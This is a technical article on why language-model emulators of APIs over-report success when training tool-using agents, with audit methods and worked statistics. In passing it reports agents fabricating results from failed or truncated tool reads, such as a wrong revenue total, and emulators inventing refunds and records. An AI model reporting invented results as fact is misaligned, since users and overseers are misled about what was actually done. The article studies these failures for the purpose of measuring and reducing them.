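# Success bias and missing failures in API responses emulated by language models

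## Emulated tools and the ways real services fail

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling other software (its tools) and reading the results. Many tools are APIs (application programming interfaces), which let one program request data or an action from another, usually over a network. Agents get better at using tools with practice, which requires something to answer their calls. Some developers connect agents to real services, while others write an executable environment, in which the tools are real code acting on stored state. Others prompt a second language model to emulate the tools. This emulator reads each call and writes the response that the tool would have returned, without running anything.

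Emulators are cheap and flexible, but they tend to return successful responses, while real services time out, refuse requests, go down, and often find nothing to return. Success bias is an emulator's tendency to report success more often than the real service would on the same calls. Measuring or correcting it requires a clear idea of what counts as a failure, and of which failures can be predicted from the information available to the emulator.

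### From tool call to response

A developer describes each tool to the agent in a specification: a name, a sentence or two on what the tool does, and the arguments it accepts, with their types. To fetch an order, the agent writes a structured line such as `get_order(order_id="88213")`. The program around the model parses this line, runs the tool and pastes the response into the text that the model reads before its next step. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, a benchmark of tool errors in e-commerce, write the loop as

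aₜ = A(q, hₜ, T),  oₜ = E(aₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

Here q is the task, T the set of tools and hₜ the history up to step t. The agent A picks an action aₜ, the environment E returns an observation oₜ, and both are appended to the history. The loop runs until the agent stops or reaches its step limit. A rollout is one complete attempt, with all its calls and responses. The update rule does not check whether oₜ is true, and the agent's later decisions depend on it even if it is false.

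Even real tools can return responses that don't match what they actually did. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, call a tool atomic if its response faithfully reports how the call changed the state of the world. Many real tools are not atomic. For example, a payment request can succeed even though the server's reply is lost, in which case the agent reads an error.

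With an emulator, E is a model and a prompt. Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026), in *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, describe StateGen, a PayPal system for producing training conversations, in which two models share the work:

rₜ ~ LLM_tool(template, Sₜ₋₁, aₜ),  Sₜ = LLM_state(Sₜ₋₁, aₜ, rₜ)

The first model samples a response based on the tool's instructions, the current state S and the call, and the second model updates S. S is now a written record, with no real system to check it against. Simpler emulators don't keep this record.

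### Why developers replace real services

Calls to real APIs cost money and take time. *GTM* (2025), which presents a model trained to imitate tools, names both as obstacles to reinforcement learning. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) add to these obstacles access keys, usage quotas, rate limits (caps on how often a client may call) and interfaces that change or vanish. An agent that is still learning also makes mistakes, which can have real side effects. In *Gecko*, which presents an emulator for rehearsing calls before real execution, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point to accidental posts, deleted files, and emails and orders that are hard to take back.

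An executable replica avoids most of this, but *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) notes that building a custom one takes a lot of expert labour. Some newer systems generate the replica's code automatically. Emulation needs only a description of each tool. Castellani and colleagues released 73,883 emulated tools in 6,800 environments.

In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested 16,464 public APIs from ToolBench, an older benchmark, using calls written by GPT-4 Turbo. Only 44.4% succeeded, while 49.2% were unavailable and 6.4% refused authorisation. These figures overstate the instability, because 4,247 of the 8,095 "unavailable" cases were parsing errors caused by the benchmark's own processing of the documentation. Excluding those, about 60% succeeded, which is still far too low for reproducible experiments.

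Their remedy was an emulator that responds when neither a stored response nor the live API is available. When they then disabled half of the working tools, agents' scores barely changed. That stability is the goal for a benchmark, but it means that an agent trained with the emulator never encounters the outage.

Training on emulated data works, as measured by standard benchmarks. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on equal amounts of emulated and real-environment data. The two versions scored about the same on OfficeBench and AgentBench, and the version trained on emulated data scored higher on τ²-Bench, which tests customer service for airlines and shops. But these scores are weak evidence of how an agent handles outages. AgentBench assumes clean, deterministic tools, as Kalappurackal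 Mansoor and colleagues observe, so an agent could score well on it without being able to handle a failed service.

### What the emulator has to go on

Every emulator receives the tool's specification and the arguments of the current call, but designs differ in what else they include. Guo and colleagues supply the documentation and up to five stored examples of real calls. Li and colleagues supply the history of the rollout, the expected response format and one reference transcript. Gecko keeps a running summary, in which "apples in cart: 3" becomes "apples in cart: 2" after one is removed. Snowglobe, the system in *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), tests customer-service agents with a partial starting state and rules for keeping responses consistent, and deliberately has no database. StateGen keeps a fuller record, which can include account balances, transactions and the status of identity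 checks.

These inputs do not include the production database, and they include the server load and the calling account's permissions only if somebody has written them into the prompt. An example from Li and colleagues shows how the emulator supplies missing information. The agent requests the profile of a user called `nina_cho_7712`, and the emulator's reasoning records that the reference transcript contains no such call. The emulator then takes what it can from a reservation and fills in the rest of the profile with "plausible data", including an email address, a New York street address and a date of birth. This does no harm when the task assumes the user exists, and Li and colleagues present it as a strength. But it gives the wrong result when the correct response is that no such record exists.

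Timeouts are a harder case because a real one happens when a machine is busy or a connection drops, and nothing in the prompt has that effect, so an emulated timeout appears only if the model writes it.

### Two uses of emulated rollouts

In supervised fine-tuning, the agent learns to reproduce the agent's side of finished transcripts. Li and colleagues had a model write whole transcripts in one go, including the user's requests, the agent's reasoning, the tool calls and the tool responses. They expanded about 5,000 seed examples from airline and retail tasks into 90,000. Training covers only the agent's words, with the tool responses as context. Castellani and colleagues had a large model work through tasks with emulated tools, then trained smaller models on the resulting transcripts. With either method, the agent can only imitate reactions to tool responses that appear in the transcripts.

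In reinforcement learning, the agent makes its own calls, the emulator answers each one, and the rollout earns a reward at the end. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini both wrote the responses and judged the finished rollout, giving 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, with no real service used at either stage. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) combine the two uses in *Adaptive Tool Generation with Models as Tools and Reinforcement Learning*, with supervised training on emulated transcripts followed by reinforcement learning.

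Both projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 in their DeepSeekMath paper. The agent attempts one task several times, 16 in the runs of Li and colleagues, and the algorithm scores each rollout i against its own group:

advantageᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

R stands for the rewards in the group. Training makes actions more likely if they come from rollouts with a positive advantage and less likely if they come from rollouts with a negative advantage. If 4 of 16 rollouts earn a 1 and the rest earn a 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group makes no action more or less likely. An emulator affects this calculation through the responses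 it gives during each rollout and, where it also does the grading, by setting R.

### Kinds of failure

A caller error is a mistake in the call itself. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, lists wrong argument names, types and values, and calls to functions that do not exist. A service failure affects a correct call and is caused by the service or its state, such as a timeout, a rate limit, an outage or a denied permission.

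This difference in cause matters for emulation because the emulator's prompt contains the evidence for most caller errors. Gecko checks argument types and required fields with fixed rules, which caught every such error in its tests. It uses a language model to check for errors of meaning, such as "Apple Inc." where a stock tool expects the ticker AAPL, and caught 63–71% of those, depending on the model. Castellani and colleagues manually inspected 200 emulated responses to both faulty and valid calls and found 94% correct. So emulators can write errors well when the specification or supplied data gives grounds for them, but most service failures have no such grounds.

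Failures also differ in whether the response shows that something went wrong. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) counts timeouts, authentication errors and rate limits among the explicit failures. A silent failure looks normal but is truncated, stale or wrong. Zhang, Lin and colleagues define a silent error as a result that differs from the correct one in a way that matters to the task, yet is plausible, fits the expected format and has no sign of failure. In their example, a profile tool labels a football fan's interest "blockchain" after an update because a video he watched mentioned fan tokens.

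In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), a truncated read returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750.

The remaining axis is duration. A transient failure disappears on a later attempt, while a persistent one lasts for the whole rollout. Kaynar and colleagues classify timeouts, network errors and locked databases as transient, and denied permissions and missing files as persistent. A denial that an administrator might lift within the hour in production is still persistent for an agent whose rollout ends in two minutes. Caller errors fit this axis loosely, because the identical call keeps failing but a corrected one succeeds.

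The responses below are illustrative. The numbers are HTTP status codes, with which web services report the outcome of a request; 200 means success.

| Cause | Signal | Duration | Example response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller error | Explicit | Until the agent corrects the call | `400: missing required argument "order_id"` |
| Caller error | Silent | Until the agent corrects the call | `200`, with every customer's orders, because the service ignored a misspelt filter |
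| Service failure | Explicit | Transient | `503: service temporarily unavailable` |
| Service failure | Explicit | Persistent | `403: this account may not issue refunds` |
| Service failure | Silent | Transient | `200: {"refund_status": "none"}`, seconds after a refund, from a database copy that lags behind |
| Service failure | Silent | Persistent | `200`, with the first 50 of 120 orders and no sign that any are missing |

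A denied permission counts here as a service failure, because the call was well formed and rewriting it would not help. In HTTP, though, it is a client error, with a status code in the 400s.

Some cases don't fit neatly into the grid. The lost payment reply counts as explicit because the agent reads an error, but the error misleads the agent about what happened, and a plain retry could charge the customer twice.

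An empty result is a failure only if it is false. A search for the open orders of a customer who has none should return an empty list, and a booking tool should report that no seat is available on a full flight, which Castellani and colleagues give as an example of reliable emulation. The agent can act on such results. If the orders exist but the service failed to load them, the same empty list is a silent failure. Only the stored data can show which case has occurred, because the response is the same in both. Kaynar and colleagues therefore tested a valid empty result separately from a denial and from misleading partial data.

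### A refund for an order that does not exist

Suppose a customer asks for a refund but mistypes the order number. The agent calls `refund_order(order_id="88213", amount=49.90, reason="damaged")`. A real service looks for order 88213 in its database, doesn't find it, and returns `404: order not found` without issuing a refund. A competent agent then asks the customer to check the number or searches for the order by email address.

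An emulator without a state record cannot check whether order 88213 exists. A refund call for that order names an existing tool and includes every required argument with the right type. The specification describes what a refund response contains, so the emulator writes `200: {"refund_id": "RF-20417", "status": "processed", "amount": 49.90}`. It has now invented both the refund and the order. If the agent then looks up the order, an emulator that tries to stay consistent with the history is likely to supply a product, a delivery date and a shipping address. Khedar and colleagues describe how a single made-up fact spreads through a conversation in this way, and call such inventions the dominant failure of emulators that work from a prompt alone.

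Supervised training on the transcript teaches the model to imitate the agent's assurance that the money is on its way. In reinforcement learning, a grader that sees only the transcript has no reason to withhold the reward, because the transcript shows a completed refund.

The mistyped number is a caller error that can be detected from a state record but not from a specification. StateGen's instructions require an error whenever the record shows that a transaction does not exist. Khedar and colleagues report an average score of 9.66 out of 10 on "tool-call hallucination" over 49,331 conversations. However, a language model assigned the scores, and the criterion is whether the *agent* invented calls or results, so the average is weak evidence about the emulator's own responses. A state record such as a list of orders also does not help the emulator produce timeouts.

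The processed refund is a false success: an emulated success for a call that the real service would have failed. A false error is the reverse, an emulated error for a call that the real service would have completed. Over any set of calls,

success bias = emulator's success rate − real service's success rate = (false successes − false errors) / all calls

Suppose a real service fails 10 of 100 calls, and the emulator turns 9 of those failures into successes and wrongly rejects one good call. The emulator then produces 98 successes where the real service produces 90, a bias of 8 percentage points. The bias can also be negative. The emulator in *Firefly* (2026) answers from recordings of real calls and returns an explicit error when no recording applies. This keeps invented responses out of the rollout but introduces some false errors.

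The formula does not detect one common kind of fabrication. When the real service would return an empty list and the emulator returns three made-up orders, both calls count as successes. Detecting the fabrication requires comparing the contents of the responses.

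## Why emulators answer with success

An emulator with no list of orders has no way to check whether order 88213 exists, and missing data of this kind accounts for some false successes. Developers also push emulators towards success by prompting for it, training on data from which they have removed most failures, and discarding tasks and transcripts in which something went wrong. Published prompts and data-cleaning rules document these choices well, but the effect of each choice on the failure rate mostly has to be inferred, because a prompt shows what a developer asked for and not how often the emulator produced it.

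### Prompts that ask for success

Gecko, which Zhang and colleagues built for rehearsing calls, gives its emulator the most explicit instructions. When the agent looks for data that the state record lacks, the emulator must make up realistic values "instead of returning not-found or error responses". When the agent creates, changes or deletes something, the emulator must report success unless that would contradict an earlier response.

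In the refund example, a lookup of order 88213 would therefore produce an order. A separate model updates the state record after each call, and in one of its modes it stores made-up data as "ground truth". The refund is then consistent with the record and goes through. Gecko's argument checks can still return an error, but the model that checks for semantic errors is told to accept any argument it is unsure about.

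These rules suit an agent that rehearses a plan before executing it for real. A false "not found" could make the agent abandon a good plan, whereas the real service will still expose a false success. Zhang and colleagues also see potential for Gecko in data synthesis and reinforcement learning, but when a model trains on emulated responses, no real execution follows. A developer who reused the prompt there would therefore lose the check that exposes false successes.

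StableToolBench's prompt defines a response with two fields, one for errors and one for content. Guo and colleagues specify that the error field "should remain empty" and that the content should be informative and run to 100 to 200 words. If the stored examples are mostly error messages, they tell the emulator to use its own judgement and write something relevant. The length rule alone discourages real errors and correct empty results, since "order not found" is three words long and an empty list has none.

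The bias toward success matters more in StableToolBench because the system uses the emulator as a last resort, for calls that the real service has just failed to answer, and stores its responses for later runs. Nearly every success the emulator writes is therefore false as a record of how the service behaved that day. But Guo and colleagues wanted the response that the API would have given when it worked, which fits the benchmark's aim of stable scores.

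Later projects reused the wording. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a model called MirrorAPI to imitate real APIs, and its default prompt keeps the empty error field. They add a passage explaining that calls can fail because of invalid parameters, authentication problems or server errors, but then tell the model to give a response that reflects the API's intended function, "even if the input parameters are incorrect".

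*CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how agents handle tool errors, uses the same passage word for word. StableToolBench's published prompt lacks it, although the opening lines of all three prompts match.

CRITICTOOL's prompt is less one-sided than that passage suggests. It also requires the emulator to check every parameter strictly and return an error if one is missing, unexpected or of the wrong type, so the two instructions conflict when a call is faulty. If the request is explicitly for a failed call, and most stored examples show errors despite valid parameters, the emulator picks a service failure at random from a list that includes rate limits, denied permissions, exhausted quotas, timeouts and connection errors, but without such a request, a correct call succeeds.

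TRUSTEE, the training system in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, uses an 8-billion-parameter model as its emulator. Its prompt begins by telling the model to check whether the call is readable, the tool exists, the required arguments are present, and their types and values make sense. The emulator returns an error if the call fails these checks, and "realistic execution output" with concrete, specific data if it passes. All four sample error messages describe faults in the call, such as a missing recipient for an email.

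The TRUSTEE emulator also grades each call by how well it serves the user's intent, which the prompt supplies. The lowest grade covers calls that are malformed, have missing arguments or "will fail". No grade covers a good call that fails through no fault of the agent. TRUSTEE makes its tasks harder as the agent improves, by varying the number of tools and turns, the detail of the agent's instructions, the user's expertise and clarity, and the strictness of the grading. It does not vary the reliability of the tools.

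| Prompt | Faulty call | Record missing from the emulator's input | Correct call, failing service |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench | Error field stays empty | No specific rule; response needs practical content | No provision |
| MirrorAPI (default) | Intended output | No specific rule; response needs practical content | Mentioned as a possibility, but error field stays empty |
| Gecko | Separate checks return an error | Emulator must invent the record | No provision |
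| CRITICTOOL | Strict checks return an error, but the prompt also asks for the intended output | No specific rule | Random service failure, on request only |
| TRUSTEE | Error | No specific rule; valid calls get specific data | No provision |

As the last column shows, none of the prompts has the emulator fail a correct call in the normal course of a rollout. They differ on whether a faulty call should fail.

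### Training data without service failures

An emulator can also learn from examples how a service fails. To train MirrorAPI, Guo and colleagues called thousands of public APIs and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 95,272 pairs of requests and responses. Their procedure removes failures at five points:

1. Trial calls identified the APIs that were working, and Guo and colleagues generated requests only for those.
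2. A request that failed got further attempts, up to three in all. If a service fails one call in ten at random, all three attempts fail only once in a thousand (0.1³).
3. Keyword rules removed the remaining failures, except for around 10,000 that came from missing or incorrect parameters.
4. GPT-4o removed responses that did not fit the API's documentation. Its instructions accept an error message as a good response to a malformed request, and make no such allowance for a well-formed one.
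5. GPT-4o then wrote additional pairs modelled on the real ones, and Guo and colleagues dropped those with identical requests but different responses. A transient failure produces exactly this pattern, because the same call fails once and then succeeds.

The keyword rules also remove some correct results. They treat "not found", "not available" and the code 404 as signs that an API is out of service, so they would discard a truthful "order not found". Another rule treats the word "connection" as a sign of a network error and, if applied literally, would discard a flight search that lists a connection in Denver.

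Guo and colleagues had applied nearly the same rules to StableToolBench's store of past responses, removing roughly half of the entries and leaving 164,980. They kept some errors for realism, but most of the examples the emulator draws from this store are successes. This may matter as much as the instruction about the error field, since a language model tends to continue the pattern of the examples in its prompt.

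Keeping the parameter errors does not preserve a fraction of the service failures, as one might hope. Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce the responses in its training data, given the request and the documentation. Take an illustrative set of 1,000 real calls, of which 100 are faulty and all fail. Of the 900 correct calls, 90 run into a service failure. If a developer removes those 90 and keeps the rest, the chance that a correct call fails changes as follows:

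before filtering: P(failure | correct call) = 90 / 900 = 10%

after filtering: P(failure | correct call) = 0 / 810 = 0%

In the filtered data, a call fails if and only if it is faulty, and the 100 remaining errors reinforce this rule. A model trained on this data can become very good at reproducing caller errors while never producing an outage. The overall failure rate would not reveal this, since 100 of the remaining 910 calls still fail.

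The error generator for GTM, the model trained to imitate tools, has the same gap. It produces four types of error, all caused by the caller. GTM's developers chose which errors to create and MirrorAPI's chose which to keep, but neither model has examples of a correct call that fails. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that MirrorAPI does not address connectivity problems, and suggest changing the prompt or inserting failures by hand.

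### Conditions that the emulator cannot see

Even with neutral instructions and unfiltered data, an emulator would rarely have enough information to predict a particular service failure, and the documentation seldom helps. Guo and colleagues use a template with fields for the name and description of the API and of the tool it belongs to, and for the required and optional parameters, but none for how the API fails. TRUSTEE takes its tools from the same family of public APIs. Gecko converts tool descriptions into a standard format, starting from the tool's purpose, inputs and expected output, so the specification leaves out any failure that the developer didn't describe.

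Guo and colleagues tried to recover some of the missing information. They gave OpenAI's o1-preview more than 40,000 requests with their real responses and asked it to explain how the API probably worked. They then trained MirrorAPI on these explanations to infer how an API works before writing a response. This could reveal a stable rule, such as a date range that the API rejects, but not how busy a server was at the moment of the call.

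Missing information explains why an emulator gets individual calls wrong, but it does not explain why its errors lean towards success. Suppose a service fails a share p of correct calls for reasons that the emulator cannot see. An emulator that returned a failure at random on a share p of those calls would have no success bias on average, although it would usually fail the wrong calls. The trouble is that this emulator looks worse on a call-by-call comparison:

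share of outcomes wrong if every call succeeds = p

share of outcomes wrong if calls fail at random at the right rate = 2p(1 − p)

Suppose a real service fails on a fraction p of calls. An emulator that always reports success is wrong on a fraction p of them, while one that reports errors at random at the same rate is wrong on 2p(1 − p), which is larger whenever p is below one half. With p = 0.1 and 100 calls, the first emulator gets 90 outcomes right but overstates the success rate by 10 percentage points. The second gets 82 right on average, with nine false successes and nine false errors, and has no bias. A developer who picks the more accurate emulator will therefore pick the biased one.

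How a model generates text can have the same effect. At a temperature of zero, a language model always takes the most likely continuation, so if it has learned that a call succeeds nine times in ten, it will write a success every time. Guo and colleagues set the temperature to zero for every model in their main comparison. Raising it would restore some variety, but only if the model gives failures a realistic probability. In StableToolBench, Guo and colleagues ran the emulator at temperatures of 0.1 and 1, and agents' scores changed by only a few points. Since the emulator's prompt rules out errors at any temperature, the result is weak evidence of what would happen with a neutral prompt.

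Developers also tend to ask only that each response be plausible. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* argues that a simulated weather report need not match the actual weather, provided that the agent learns to choose the right tool, pass the right city and date, and read the result. This is convincing for the temperature in Seattle but less convincing for whether the call succeeded, because the agent must act differently after a failure. Plausibility is also a weak test of failure rates. A thousand successes in a row from an unreliable service are implausible, but a reviewer who reads them one at a time will find nothing wrong because each is plausible on its own.

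Developers can supply some of the missing conditions. Gecko's state record includes the current user and whether that user is logged in. If the login entry is "false", the emulator has a reason to return an authentication error. But someone has to decide that the user is logged out, and Gecko builds the starting record from the task description, which usually won't include that detail.

### Failures removed by selection

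Developers also remove failures when they decide which tasks and transcripts to keep. For StableToolBench, Guo and colleagues had three language models judge whether each of 1,100 tasks was solvable, and kept 765. Under the judging prompt, a task is unsolvable if the user provides invalid information, such as a wrong email address or phone number. The task with the customer's mistyped order number would probably be removed, even though a good agent has a clear way to help. This rule makes benchmark scores easier to interpret, but it also removes tasks in which an error is the correct response.

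CRITICTOOL filters its data in a similar way before it adds errors. Huang and colleagues collected 733 reference transcripts from two older benchmarks and removed those with failed tool calls or incorrect annotations, which left 485. They started with error-free transcripts so they could control which errors they inserted. A training set built from only these transcripts would contain no failures.

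Filtering the test tasks can also make an emulator look more faithful than it is. To compare MirrorAPI with real services, Guo and colleagues ran tasks on the real APIs and discarded every task in which a tool was unavailable, leaving 158. Agents scored about as well on these tasks with MirrorAPI as with the real APIs. The comparison shows that MirrorAPI can stand in for working services, but not whether it reproduces outages, because the tasks with outages had been removed.

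A common way to prepare data for supervised fine-tuning is to keep only the transcripts in which the agent completes the task. This filter removes failures even if the emulator produces them at a realistic rate. Suppose each call fails with probability p and the agent overcomes a failure with probability r, while any failure that it does not overcome ends the task. Among the transcripts that survive,

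share of calls that failed = pr / (1 − p + pr)

With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the share falls from 10% to 5.3%, and with r = 0 it falls to zero. The value of r depends on the kind of failure. A transient timeout has a high r, so many examples survive. A denied permission with no way around it has an r of zero. The agent should then tell the user that the task cannot go ahead, but a filter that accepts only completed tasks discards every example of this. As a result, persistence always succeeds in the filtered data, although it sometimes fails with real services.

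The loss of errors during filtering is easy to overlook when the emulator does return them, because they appear in its prompt and logs. Only a count on the final training set can show whether any are left. The remedy is to have the filter accept an honest report of failure as a good ending when the fault made the task impossible.

### How much comes from the model

The best evidence on the model's own contribution comes from Guo and colleagues' comparison of emulators on APIs that MirrorAPI had not seen in training. The test had 200 calls that succeeded on the real service and 100 that failed. GPT-4o scored each emulated response out of 10 for how well it fitted the documentation and the request, with the real response as a reference. It was supposed to accept any reasonable response, even if it differed from the real one.

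| Emulator | Score on successful calls | Score on failing calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.93 | 2.06 |
| GPT-4o, inferring the API's mechanism first | 4.45 | 3.72 |
| o1-preview | 7.67 | 1.81 |
| MirrorAPI (default) | 6.86 | 8.28 |

The general-purpose models did far worse on failing calls. The best model on successful calls, o1-preview, was among the worst on failing ones, so a more capable model is not necessarily less biased. These results do not establish that language models have a built-in preference for success, because Guo and colleagues do not state which prompt the models received. If it was MirrorAPI's default prompt, the low scores reflect its instruction to leave the error field empty.

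GPT-4o's improvement when it inferred the mechanism first is ambiguous in the same way. MirrorAPI's prompt for that mode lets the emulator fill in the error field if there is "an issue with the input". If GPT-4o received the same prompt, its higher score on failing calls could come from either the extra reasoning or the more permissive instruction.

MirrorAPI's own result is easier to interpret. It ran with the default prompt, which included the instruction to give the intended output even when the parameters were incorrect, but its responses to failing calls closely matched the real ones. They scored 89.9 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording, compared with 10.7 for GPT-4o. Training on about 10,000 examples of failure was enough to outweigh the instruction, even in a much smaller model and on unfamiliar APIs. Training can therefore largely remove the tendency to report success,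 at least for the failures in the training data. The 100 failing calls came from only 22 APIs, and after the filtering they should all be parameter errors, so the result does not extend to outages.

Models can also write service failures on request. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o write an outage for a tool when they had no recorded one and could not call the tool. It is less certain that such failures are usable. Only 18.63% of the error data they generated passed manual review, but that figure also covers simulated mistakes by agents, so it doesn't show how many of the outages were usable.

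Some emulators err in the opposite direction. In the audit by Castellani and colleagues, 58.3% of the emulator's mistakes were error responses to valid calls. Firefly is designed to return an error whenever none of its recorded calls applies. Even when an emulator's instructions favor success, a grader can be no more lenient with emulated responses than with real ones. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge whether an agent had completed its tasks, using either real or emulated tool responses. It rejected 87.5% of failed attempts with both kinds of response, but accepted only 91.3% of successful attempts with emulated responses, compared with 96.7% with real ones. The failed attempts resulted from the agent's own choices, so the test included no outages that the emulator could have hidden.

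For service failures, most of the bias comes from the design of these systems. Their developers ruled such failures out, removed them from the data, or never gave the emulator a reason to produce one, and any of these is enough to make them disappear, whatever the model's own tendencies. For missing records and caller errors, it is less clear how much of the bias comes from the design and how much from the model. Language models may well tend towards success when a call looks valid, but scores obtained with an unknown prompt can't show how strong that tendency is. Measuring it would require running the same model on the same calls with a neutral prompt and with one that favours success, and comparing both sets of responses with those of the real service.

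A neutral prompt would allow the emulator to return a timeout, but the emulator would still lack information about how often the service times out and on which calls. That information has to come from logs of the real service or from the developer's choice.

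## How to measure an emulator's missing failures

A developer who has logs of the real service can measure success bias directly by replaying logged calls through the emulator and comparing the outcomes. The log provides the ground truth for this comparison, because it records whether each real call succeeded. Zhang and colleagues note that Gecko's emulated responses are hard to evaluate because there is no ground truth for them, which is a fair objection when judging a response's contents, since many different product descriptions would be acceptable.

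### The audit, step by step

1. Collect calls with known real outcomes. Draw them at random from the logs, and keep every attempt as a separate entry, including those that the client later retried. Save the arguments, the earlier calls in the session, the response and, if possible, the stored data at that moment.
2. Label each failure by type, such as a missing argument, a record that does not exist, a timeout, a rate limit or a denied permission.
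3. Replay each call through the emulator with the prompt, temperature, state record and retry rules used in training. Supply the recorded history, not the emulator's own earlier responses, so that one mistake does not spread to later calls.
4. Count the false successes and false errors for each type.
5. Compare the emulator's overall share of failures with the real service's share, and then do the same for each type.

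A random sample may contain very few examples of a rare failure. The developer can add more examples from the logs but has to leave them out of step 5, because they would inflate the real service's failure share.

Failures need careful labelling because a broad category can combine different kinds. When Guo and colleagues tested the public APIs in ToolBench, they sorted the errors by keyword. After excluding parsing errors caused by the benchmark itself, they found that 20% of the remaining 12,217 calls failed to connect, 9% lacked authorisation, 5% returned "not found" and 5% failed because the API's parameters had changed. But the connection category also covers rate limits and timeouts, and the "not found" category includes internal server errors, so a missing record would be counted together with a server crash.

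The emulator's outcomes can be just as easy to misread. In one example from Castellani and colleagues, the agent asks for a regulation with an invalid ID. The emulator returns status code 200, but the response text is an error message about the ID. A script that reads only the code would wrongly count this as a success, even though an agent that reads the text would see the error. The audit should judge the outcome by whichever part the agent sees, and record such contradictions separately.

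Evaluators should replay each call several times, even at a temperature of zero. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested language models as simulators of a board game and a betting market. At temperature zero, the commercial model GPT-6-Sol gave the same prediction every time in only 3 of 17 groups of repeated prompts. The smaller models that the researchers had fine-tuned did so in all 17.

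### A worked audit of 200 calls

Suppose a developer draws 200 calls from the logs of an online shop. On the real service, 170 succeeded and 30 failed. The emulator returns success for 24 of the 30 failed calls and errors for 5 of the 170 successful ones.

| Type of failure | Real failures | Emulator also failed | False successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrongly typed argument | 6 | 5 | 1 |
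| Record does not exist | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Timeout or outage | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Rate limit | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Denied permission | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 6 | 24 |

The main results are:

false-success rate = 24 / 30 = 80%

false-error rate = 5 / 170 = 2.9%

emulator's failure share = (6 + 5) / 200 = 5.5%

real service's failure share = 30 / 200 = 15%

success bias = (24 − 5) / 200 = 9.5 percentage points

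Accuracy would hide most of this, because the emulator gets 171 of the 200 outcomes right (85.5%), while one that always reported success would get 85%. The failure share alone also overstates how well the emulator does, because 5 of the 11 errors it returned were for calls that the real service completed. An agent trained with this emulator would see about a third as many errors as it should, and nearly half of those would be false.

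The breakdown by type helps in choosing a remedy. The emulator catches most malformed arguments, rarely reports that a record doesn't exist, and never produces a service failure. Giving it a list of existing orders might fix many of the missing-record cases, but wouldn't make it produce timeouts.

Only some rows support a call-by-call comparison. A false success on a call with a missing argument is clearly a mistake. But an emulator has no information about what causes a timeout, so even one with the right timeout rate would usually time out on the wrong calls. For timeouts, outages and most rate limits, the developer should instead compare the share of calls that fail (12 of 200 for the real service and none for the emulator). Denied permissions can be compared call by call once the prompt includes the account's permissions, because they are then predictable.

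With only 30 failures, the 80% is a rough estimate. Its 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%, and the interval for the false-error rate runs from about 1% to 7%. The direction of the bias is much more certain. The emulator and the service disagreed on 29 calls. If there were no bias, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 5 would occur in about one audit in 1,800.

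The individual rows are weaker evidence. The emulator missed all three denied permissions, but an emulator that caught 60% of them would still miss three in a row about 6% of the time (0.4³). Extra examples from the logs are most useful for these rows.

These calculations assume the calls are independent. If all eight timeouts came from one ten-minute outage, they are closer to one observation than eight, and the sample should cover more days and tools.

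### What zero timeouts in 300 calls proves

A developer without logs of the real service can still count how often the emulator produces each kind of failure. Suppose the emulator answers 300 ordinary, correct calls and never returns a timeout. If its true timeout rate is p, the chance of this result is

P(no timeouts in 300 calls) = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

At p = 1%, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. A rate above 1% would produce zero timeouts less than 5% of the time, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For n calls with no timeouts, the upper bound is close to 3 / n.

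Whether the absence of timeouts in 300 emulated calls reveals a bias depends on how often the real service times out. If the service times out on 3% of calls, an emulator with the same rate would produce no timeouts in 300 calls only about once in 9,000 tries, so the emulator almost certainly produces too few. If the service times out on 0.5% of calls, an accurate emulator would produce none about 22% of the time, so the result is very weak evidence of bias.

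The bound is also looser than it sounds for an agent that makes many calls. At a timeout rate of 1% per call, about 18% of rollouts with 20 calls would include at least one timeout. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 calls, which is easy because a training run logs far more. The calls must vary, though, since sending one request 300 times shows only how the emulator responds to that request.

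### Published tests of caller errors

Few emulator developers have published an audit against logs. The closest tests mostly cover caller errors, for which the specification gives the correct outcome. Castellani and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests on SynthTools. They made four kinds of test calls and checked the responses by hand, by comparison with running code, and with a language model as judge.

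| Test call | Correct response | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the schema, e.g. a missing argument | Error | 95.9% (model judge) |
| Breaks a documented rule or contradicts the stored data | Error | 83.6% (model judge) |
| Valid, with no matching stored data | New, realistic data | 82.5% (model judge) |
| Valid, with the answer in the stored data | That answer | 98% (automatic comparison) |

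The manual check mentioned earlier, which found 94% correct, covered the first three kinds of call. The automatic comparison used 498 responses of the fourth kind.

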